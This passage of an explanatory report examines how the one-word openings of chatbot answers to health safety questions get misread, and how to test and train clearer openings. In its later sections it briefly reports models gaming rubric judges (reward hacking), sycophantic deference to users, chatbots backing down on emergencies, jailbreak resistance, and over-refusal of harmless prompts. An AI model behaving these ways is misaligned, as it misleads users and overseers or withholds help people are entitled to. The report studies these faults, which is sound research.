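| **Misreading rate** | | **7.7%** | **2.1%** |

For the "Yes" reply, the sum is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.077. Nearly two-thirds of the misreadings come from the tenth of readers who stop after one word.

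The shares of readers who stop at each point are the least certain part of the estimate, because nobody has measured how many people stop at the first word of a chatbot's reply. If only 2% stopped there and the other 8% read to the end, the rates would fall to 3.8% and 1.4%. The second reply would still be better, but by less. Developers should publish the chance of a wrong action at each stopping point as well as the total, so that others can recalculate the total when better data on reading habits appear.

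Testing the full reply is also essential. Suppose the second opening confused people who read to the end, and 9% of them chose the wrong action instead of 1%. Its misreading rate would rise to 7.7%, cancelling out the benefit to hurried readers.

The formula assumes that people who choose to stop reading early behave like people whom researchers stop early. This may be wrong, because a parent who looks away after "Yes" may be more tired or more certain of the answer than the average participant, and so more likely to misread the reply.

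### Weighting by harm

A misread answer could lead someone to throw out good rice, which wastes a meal, or to give honey to a baby, which could cause a serious illness. An earlier study of voice assistants shows how to account for this difference in harm. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) gave 54 people written medical problems to solve with Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. Participants asked questions in their own words and then said what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each action could cause, from 0 for none to 4 for death.

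Participants reached a decision in 168 tasks. In 49 of these, the chosen action could have caused harm, and in 27 it could have killed someone. The researchers examined 44 harmful cases closely and found five in which the participant had asked a complete question and received a correct answer. In four of the five, the participant misinterpreted the answer, and in the other, the spoken answer was too long to follow and the participant acted on part of it. Five cases is a small number, and the assistants were much weaker than today's, but these cases show that a correct answer can still lead to a harmful decision.

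To weight the misreading rate by harm, a developer multiplies the chance of each wrong action by its harm rating and adds the results. Suppose people misread one reply 7.7% of the time with mild harm, rated 1, and another 2.1% of the time with possible death, rated 4. The weighted scores are 0.077 and 0.084, so the second reply is slightly worse even though people misread it less often.

These scores look more exact than they are. The scale only ranks harms, so a death may score four times as high as a bruise even though it is far more than four times as bad. A developer could give the worst outcomes larger weights, but it would be clearer to report potentially fatal misreadings separately. Experts should rate mistakes in both directions, since someone who wrongly stops taking a medicine can also be harmed.

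### How many readers are enough?

A test can find no misreadings even if people sometimes misread the reply. If they misread it 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no misreadings in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 trials without a misreading, the true rate could still be about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate is three divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a misreading.

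It is important that the answers are independent. If 30 people answer ten questions each, their 300 answers contain less information than one answer each from 300 people, because someone who misreads "yes" once is likely to do it again. And if 300 people all read the same reply, their answers provide little information about the assistant's other replies.

Large differences in error rates can be found with far fewer readers than small ones. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 50% error rate from a 10% one would take about 20 readers for each opening, while telling 2% from 1% would take about 2,300. A small company could therefore test what people do after reading only the first word, where a bad opening should do the most damage, but would struggle to compare full replies.

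### What existing evaluations score

The best-known related evaluations score whole replies. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI published in March 2026 to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. The test has 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the Spec, each with a short note on what a good reply must do. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the note and the full reply, and scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

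GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they haven't weighted the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The test also has fewer than three prompts per point, so it measures any one behaviour only roughly. The grader could give full marks to "Yes. Honey can carry spores that cause botulism, so wait until she turns one", because the advice is complete and correct. OpenAI could adapt the test by adding framing pairs and giving the grader only the first sentence.

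HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is closer in subject. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and that 262 physicians helped build it. Each conversation ends with a question for the model. Physicians wrote a checklist for each conversation, with 48,562 items in all. TechRound reports that an item can add as many as ten points, or subtract points if the reply misdirects the user.

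The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* says HealthBench measures accuracy, completeness, communication quality, understanding of context and following instructions. It doesn't list a separate score for the opening. A checklist could include an item such as "tells the parent not to give honey", but a reply would earn the points wherever that advice appeared. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* explains that the 2026 follow-up, HealthBench Professional, is for clinical work. Clinicians know far more than a worried parent, so this benchmark is even less suited to finding openings that mislead the public.

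*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses paired questions to test whether a model answers safe prompts and refuses dangerous ones. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as one about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 similar prompts that are dangerous, such as one about killing a person. Unlike the prompts in a framing pair, the prompts in each of these pairs ask about different facts. *XSTest* also counts any direct attempt to answer as a success, however inaccurate, so a wrong "yes" would pass.

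They tried a simple program that looked only at how each reply began and counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals. It wrongly counted GPT-4's answer to a question about disposing of a dead hamster, which began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". A program that flags every reply beginning with "yes" would make similar mistakes, because it would flag good openings such as "Yes, you can take ibuprofen while breastfeeding".

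Röttger and colleagues also found replies that contradicted themselves, such as one that called killing time at the airport unsafe and then suggested ways to do it. They classed replies that mixed refusing and answering as partial refusals. They sorted one Llama 2 version's replies to safe prompts by hand and counted 21.6% as partial refusals, while GPT-4 counted only 5.6%. GPT-4 therefore missed most of the partial refusals, which are the replies most like a misleading opening followed by a correct explanation.

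### Good advice and poor decisions

In February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a study in *Nature Medicine* of how the public uses medical advice from chatbots. They recruited 1,298 people in Britain and used ten scenarios that doctors wrote, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly out of breath. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance.

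The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the others could use any source they liked. All participants were to make decisions about a scenario "as though they had encountered it at home", according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) gives the main results.

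| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose a correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

In one study, people with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than people without one. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* summarizes the study and reports that the chatbot users were worse at identifying the condition.

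Misreading can explain only part of this gap. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that people often left out important details or got them wrong, and that the models sometimes gave misleading information. Replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, and users struggled to tell them apart, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) reports that some users misunderstood the advice or ignored it. Bean and colleagues didn't separate these causes or record how far people read. An opening-only test could isolate misunderstanding, because every reader would start from the same question and a reply that experts had already checked.

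Better medical knowledge could not have closed most of that gap, because the three models in the study already gave the right condition nearly every time when tested alone. They date from 2024, though, and newer models have more knowledge and may generate better questions.

Bean and colleagues also concluded that neither existing benchmarks nor conversations with patients simulated by a model predict the problems real users have. A developer who had tested these chatbots only with simulated patients would have expected better decisions than real users made.

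### Who should be the reader?

In an opening-only test, experts should decide the right action, but members of the public should read the openings, because an expert such as a doctor already knows the answer. The readers should include speakers of different languages, since a Japanese speaker and an English speaker may take "yes" in opposite ways after a negative question. Bickmore and colleagues limited their 2018 study to native English speakers because the assistants could hardly understand anyone else. Doing the same today would exclude some of the people most likely to misread a bare answer.

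Recruiting people for every new model is slow and expensive, so developers will want to use models as readers. Wang and Hu tested this by giving the *Rel-A.I.* task to several models with downloadable weights. Even the best misjudged how often people would rely on an answer by an average of 22.5 percentage points. One small model never relied on the agent. Another, Phi-3.5 mini, relied on it 66–93% of the time after doubtful wording, compared with at most 15% for people.

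The models also failed to predict which subjects people would trust the agent on. The best model's estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have given an error of only 4.6 points. Wang and Hu compared their models with a single study of 50 people and didn't test the leading models of 2026.

However, a stronger model might not be a better stand-in. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models that played the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent. The most realistic model scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to people, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details at once and were seldom confused. More capable models weren't reliably more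 realistic. In an opening-only test, a capable model would probably interpret "Yes" correctly because its training covered the danger of honey for babies, so it would miss the error that the test is meant to find.

Simulated users may also represent some groups worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found the poorest match for speakers of African American and Indian English.

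Some evidence, however, supports using simulated users. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), models that had a profile of each user's background and writing style rated assistants much as people did, with a correlation of 0.7. The tasks were maths tutoring and document writing, where users read carefully and have time to respond. In *SIM-UT*, Munns and Meyer (2026) recommend simulated users as standard practice for chatbots that tell patients how urgently they need care. Their simulated patients exposed a dangerous fault in which the chatbots recognised emergencies at first but backed down when the patient played down the symptoms.

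Munns and Meyer were looking for faults, and a simulated user doesn't have to be typical to find one. But estimating how often people misread a reply requires readers who behave like the public. Developers can reasonably use models to search thousands of replies for openings that people might misread, then show those openings to people.

### Can a model do the scoring?

If readers choose from fixed answers, a few lines of code can score their choices. A developer needs a model to judge only when readers describe in their own words what they would do, or when there are too many replies for people to check.

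Model judges often agree well with experts overall but do badly on unclear cases. In *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of users who say they plan to treat themselves, GPT-4o sorted 1,200 replies as safe, unsafe or in between, and matched the physicians' final labels 94.3% of the time. On a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms, it scored 0.977 for safe replies but 0.583 for the 48 in between. Most of the physicians' disagreements also involved the in-between category. An overall score can therefore hide poor judgement on "I can't tell", which is another reason to report it separately.

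More detailed instructions may not bring model judges closer to human judgment. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the scoring rules made model judges agree more with each other but not with people, so two model judges that give the same verdict may both be wrong.

Giving the judge the right answer helps. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in 416 records of AI agents working with patients' notes and used six models as judges to find them. The judges were more reliable when they could see the clinical evidence. Seeing the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and made them worse at spotting wrongly reported values. For an opening-only test, this suggests giving the judge the action that experts agreed on and hiding the rest of the reply, which might lead it to interpret the first word too generously.

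A judge also has to notice the word "not", and models can be bad at that. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negative to questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer as before 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time. The more confident the open-weight models had been in the original answer, the more often they repeated it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports similar failures in open-weight models, including the claim that an animal that cannot fly is a bird.

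Few people would ask what isn't the capital of Spain, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a slip. A judge should handle an ordinary sentence like "Do not give her honey" far better, but nobody seems to have measured how often model judges misread negatives when they score safety advice. Developers can check their own judge by planting errors, as Ghafouri did. They could take 300 correct openings, reverse half of them by adding or removing "not", and count how many reversals the judge misses.

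## How can a model be trained to write clearer openings?

Developers can try to fix replies that can be misread by adding an instruction, checking the opening in a second pass, or training the model further. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train an assistant not to open its answers to safety questions with a bare yes or no. The closest work is on related faults, such as biased answers, sycophancy and incomplete medical advice.

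### Why ordinary training may miss the problem

Companies train assistants partly on people's choices between two replies. A rater comparing answers to "Is honey dangerous for her?" has the question on the screen, is paid to read both replies, and judges each one as a whole. The rater therefore has no reason to mark down a reply like "Yes. Honey can carry spores that cause botulism, so wait until she turns one."

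This explanation is an inference, since no study seems to have checked whether raters overlook misleading openings. Feedback from ordinary users probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Also, a parent who takes "Yes" as permission doesn't know anything has gone wrong.

Preference training does affect the start of a reply. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on shortened replies from a preference dataset. A model trained on the first 40% of each reply scored 76.4% on a standard test, against 75.9% for one trained on whole replies. A model trained on only the first quarter still scored 69.9%. They also found that preference training changed a model's word choice most near the beginning of its replies.

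Even a quarter of a long reply contains several sentences, so these results don't isolate the first one. But they suggest that training will reinforce whatever openings raters like, so "Yes" could become more common if raters are content with it.

### An instruction in the system prompt

The easiest remedy is to add a few lines to the system prompt, the standing text a company puts before every conversation. These lines could set out the six steps for wording an opening.

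A developer can write this instruction in an afternoon and compare replies to framing pairs with and without it. But it applies only to the company's own app, not to products that other businesses build on the same model. It may also conflict with other instructions, such as the one in Anthropic's published prompt to keep caveats brief.

### A second pass

The app could instead have the model check its draft before the user sees it. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) does something similar for social stereotypes, without any training. The model answers a question and then rewrites the question with the opposite framing, so that "men are more rational than women" becomes "women are more emotional than men". It then writes itself a short guideline for treating both versions fairly and revises its answer.

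The tests covered eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, the method cut the average bias score by 93% and the gap in bias between the two framings by 92%. It also helped on the test closest to a framing pair, which uses yes/no decisions about people, worded so that "yes" favours the person in one version and "no" does in the other.

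The method takes four model calls per question. Some of the benefit came from just asking for a revision. In another test, revision alone cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful replies from 4.7% to 2.9%, and the full method cut it to 1.7%. But on BBQ's gender questions, revision alone widened that model's gap between framings from 3.9 points to 5.1, while the full method narrowed it to 2.5.

To improve openings, DeFrame's guideline would have to be about readers instead of fairness. The model could read its first sentence without the question, state what a reader would do, and rewrite the sentence if that action is wrong or unclear. Without this step, DeFrame could make the advice consistent but still leave a bare "Yes" in front of it. The app would have to hold back the reply until the check finished, which is a serious drawback for a voice assistant.

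### Example replies

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example replies. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used a form of this to reduce sycophancy in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They first had a model answer plain multiple-choice questions. They then added a user remark favouring a wrong answer to each question, and trained the model to give its original reply.

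After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the user's wrong suggestion 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, improved from 62.1% to 74.0%. A variant that trained the models' internal calculations instead of their words worked about equally well against sycophancy. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) has since extended that variant to other parts of those calculations.

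Consistency training teaches a model to ignore the difference between two prompts, but the difference between "safe" and "dangerous" matters. If a developer copied the reply "No, honey isn't safe for her" from "Is honey safe for her?" to "Is honey dangerous for her?", the model would learn to answer "No" to the second question. The developer should copy only replies that suit both questions, such as "Don't give her honey until she's 12 months old." The method also assumes that the original reply is good, so someone has to remove bad replies first.

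Training examples written by an older model can lower a model's performance on other tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a general knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. It would be safer to have the current model draft the examples and then correct only their openings.

### Preference pairs that differ only in the opening

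An example gives the model only a good reply, while a preference pair also includes a worse one. If the two replies differ only in their first sentence, the model can learn only about the opening from them. Both replies in the pair below answer the question "My daughter is ten months old. Is honey dangerous for her?"

| | Opening | Rest of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | "Don't give her honey until she's 12 months old." | "Honey can carry spores that cause botulism, so babies shouldn't have any in their first year." |
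| Rejected | "Yes." | The same |

The preferred reply repeats itself a little, which is the price of keeping the rest the same.

Developers often train on such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs no separate reward model. As D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) set out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, training minimises this quantity, called the loss:

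loss = −log σ( β log [π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)] − β log [π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)] )

Here *x* is the question, *w* the preferred reply and *l* the rejected one. π is the probability the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability a frozen copy from before training gives to it. Each fraction is how many times more likely the reply has become. β is a number the developer chooses to scale the difference, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply's probability grows by a larger factor, or shrinks by a smaller one, than the rejected reply's.

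At the start, both fractions are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred reply twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.63. It falls by the same amount if the preferred reply becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two changes. In that case, both replies have become rarer, so the model must be giving other replies more often.

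Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that training a model to prefer one answer over another can make it more likely to give the opposite of what the developer wanted. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" as a one-word answer. The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" became much more likely. In a larger experiment, they used DPO to train Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

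The risk grows when the model represents the two replies in similar ways, which is a concern for pairs that share most of their text. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma et al., 2026) describes a related problem, in which DPO spreads its effect over the shared words instead of concentrating it on the few that matter. The paper adds a term that protects important words the model is unsure of. The term improved results at extracting structured records from text, but the paper did not test it on conversation.

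D'Oosterlinck and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about similar pairs. They had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to Llama 3 8B's replies, and the resulting 32,000 pairs worked better than three other datasets. But the two replies in each pair shared only about 43% of their vocabulary on average, far less than in the honey pair, so the two findings don't really conflict.

Developers can lower the risk by applying DPO to the first sentence alone, much as Qi and colleagues applied it to shortened replies. Once the shared text is removed, "Yes" and "Don't give her honey until she's 12 months old" have little in common. Developers can also add a supervised term that directly rewards the preferred reply. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that this stops the model from reaching the lowest loss just by suppressing the rejected reply. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, removing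 overly similar pairs worked better than adding such a term. Whichever remedy they choose, developers should measure the probabilities of "Yes" and the preferred opening before and after training, rather than rely on the loss.

Results from a small model may not hold for a large one. In Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy tests, DPO was the best method for Gemma 2 2B, raising its resistance from 48.9% to 72.0%, and the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering it from 86.0% to 73.0%.

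### Rewarding the opening separately

The most expensive option is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases the scores on written checklists, called rubrics. It uses about 20,000 medical prompts, each with its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. In the simplest version, a reply's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

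The best method in "Rubrics as Rewards" scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training on a single overall mark out of ten. Generic criteria such as "response is concise" did worse than criteria written for each prompt. That suggests "opens clearly" would be too vague, and that the criterion for a question about giving honey to a ten-month-old should be something like "someone who reads only the first sentence would keep honey away from the baby". The 31% figure probably overstates the gain, because GPT-4o mini both gave the rewards in training and graded the results.

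An ordinary rubric gives credit for the advice wherever it appears in the reply, so one judge would have to see only the opening while another scored the full reply. The developer would then have to combine the two scores, and a plain average is a poor way to do that. The scores in this table are invented.

| Reply | Opening score | Full-reply score | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens "Don't give her honey until she's 12 months old", then explains why | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
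| Opens "Yes", then gives the right advice | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Opens "Don't give her honey until she's 12 months old", then says a little is fine | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the two scores are averaged, the reply that contradicts its own good opening scores higher than the one that is correct but easy to misread. Multiplying the scores avoids this, because a reply then has to do well on both. But if the model opens every reply with "Yes", every reply scores zero and the model has nothing to learn from, so the developer should first use examples to teach it some good openings.

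The judge costs little to run. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on judging for a small run of 50 training steps, which raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795. For openings, most of the money would go to writing the questions, getting experts to agree on the right actions and testing the results on people.

### When the judge is wrong

Models learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They had three stronger models review the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

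In about 18% of the wrongly credited cases, the judge inferred a claim that the reply never made. In another 17%, the reply lacked a supporting element such as a reason or a qualifier. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls credit for missing information "vacuous credit". A judge with this habit could read "Yes", infer "Yes, it's dangerous, so don't give it to her", and award full marks. Hiding the question from the judge would make that inference harder.

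Training with a stronger judge still leaves problems. After this training, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's replies to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored about 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 2.9 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a reply should contain, and very little to things it should avoid.

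### Side effects and checks

If most of the training questions involve a danger, the model may learn to open every answer with "Don't". Irpan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety rules. The share of attacks that succeeded on one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless prompts the model answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%, on a set of prompts that looked harmful. They expected that mixing in suitable harmless examples would help. To train openings, about half the questions should concern safe activities, including some worded as "Is it dangerous?" For example, the right opening for a question about ibuprofen and breastfeeding is "You can take ibuprofen while breastfeeding", and opening with a warning should count as an error.

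A judge that sees only the opening sentence may favour a short, confident one that leaves out important conditions. For example, "You don't need an ambulance for a seizure" is clear but wrong for someone having their first seizure. For each question, experts should list the conditions that would change what the reader should do, and the developer should test the opening on readers to whom those conditions apply. The judge that sees the full reply can check that less urgent conditions appear later.

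A model trained on thousands of replies beginning "Don't give her" may use the same pattern where it doesn't fit, such as in an emergency or when a user asks whether honey is sweeter than sugar. Developers can check for this by counting how many replies share their first three words, and by testing the model on kinds of questions and languages that were absent from training.

A model can learn to write openings that please the judge but confuse people, and people's own ratings aren't a safe substitute for testing what they understand. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written summaries of medical research with human-written ones. According to *ReLay* (2026), people rated the two similarly but understood the human-written ones better. A developer who asks people whether an opening was clear could be misled in the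 same way. The final check should test what members of the public understand from the opening alone, using questions the model never saw in training.
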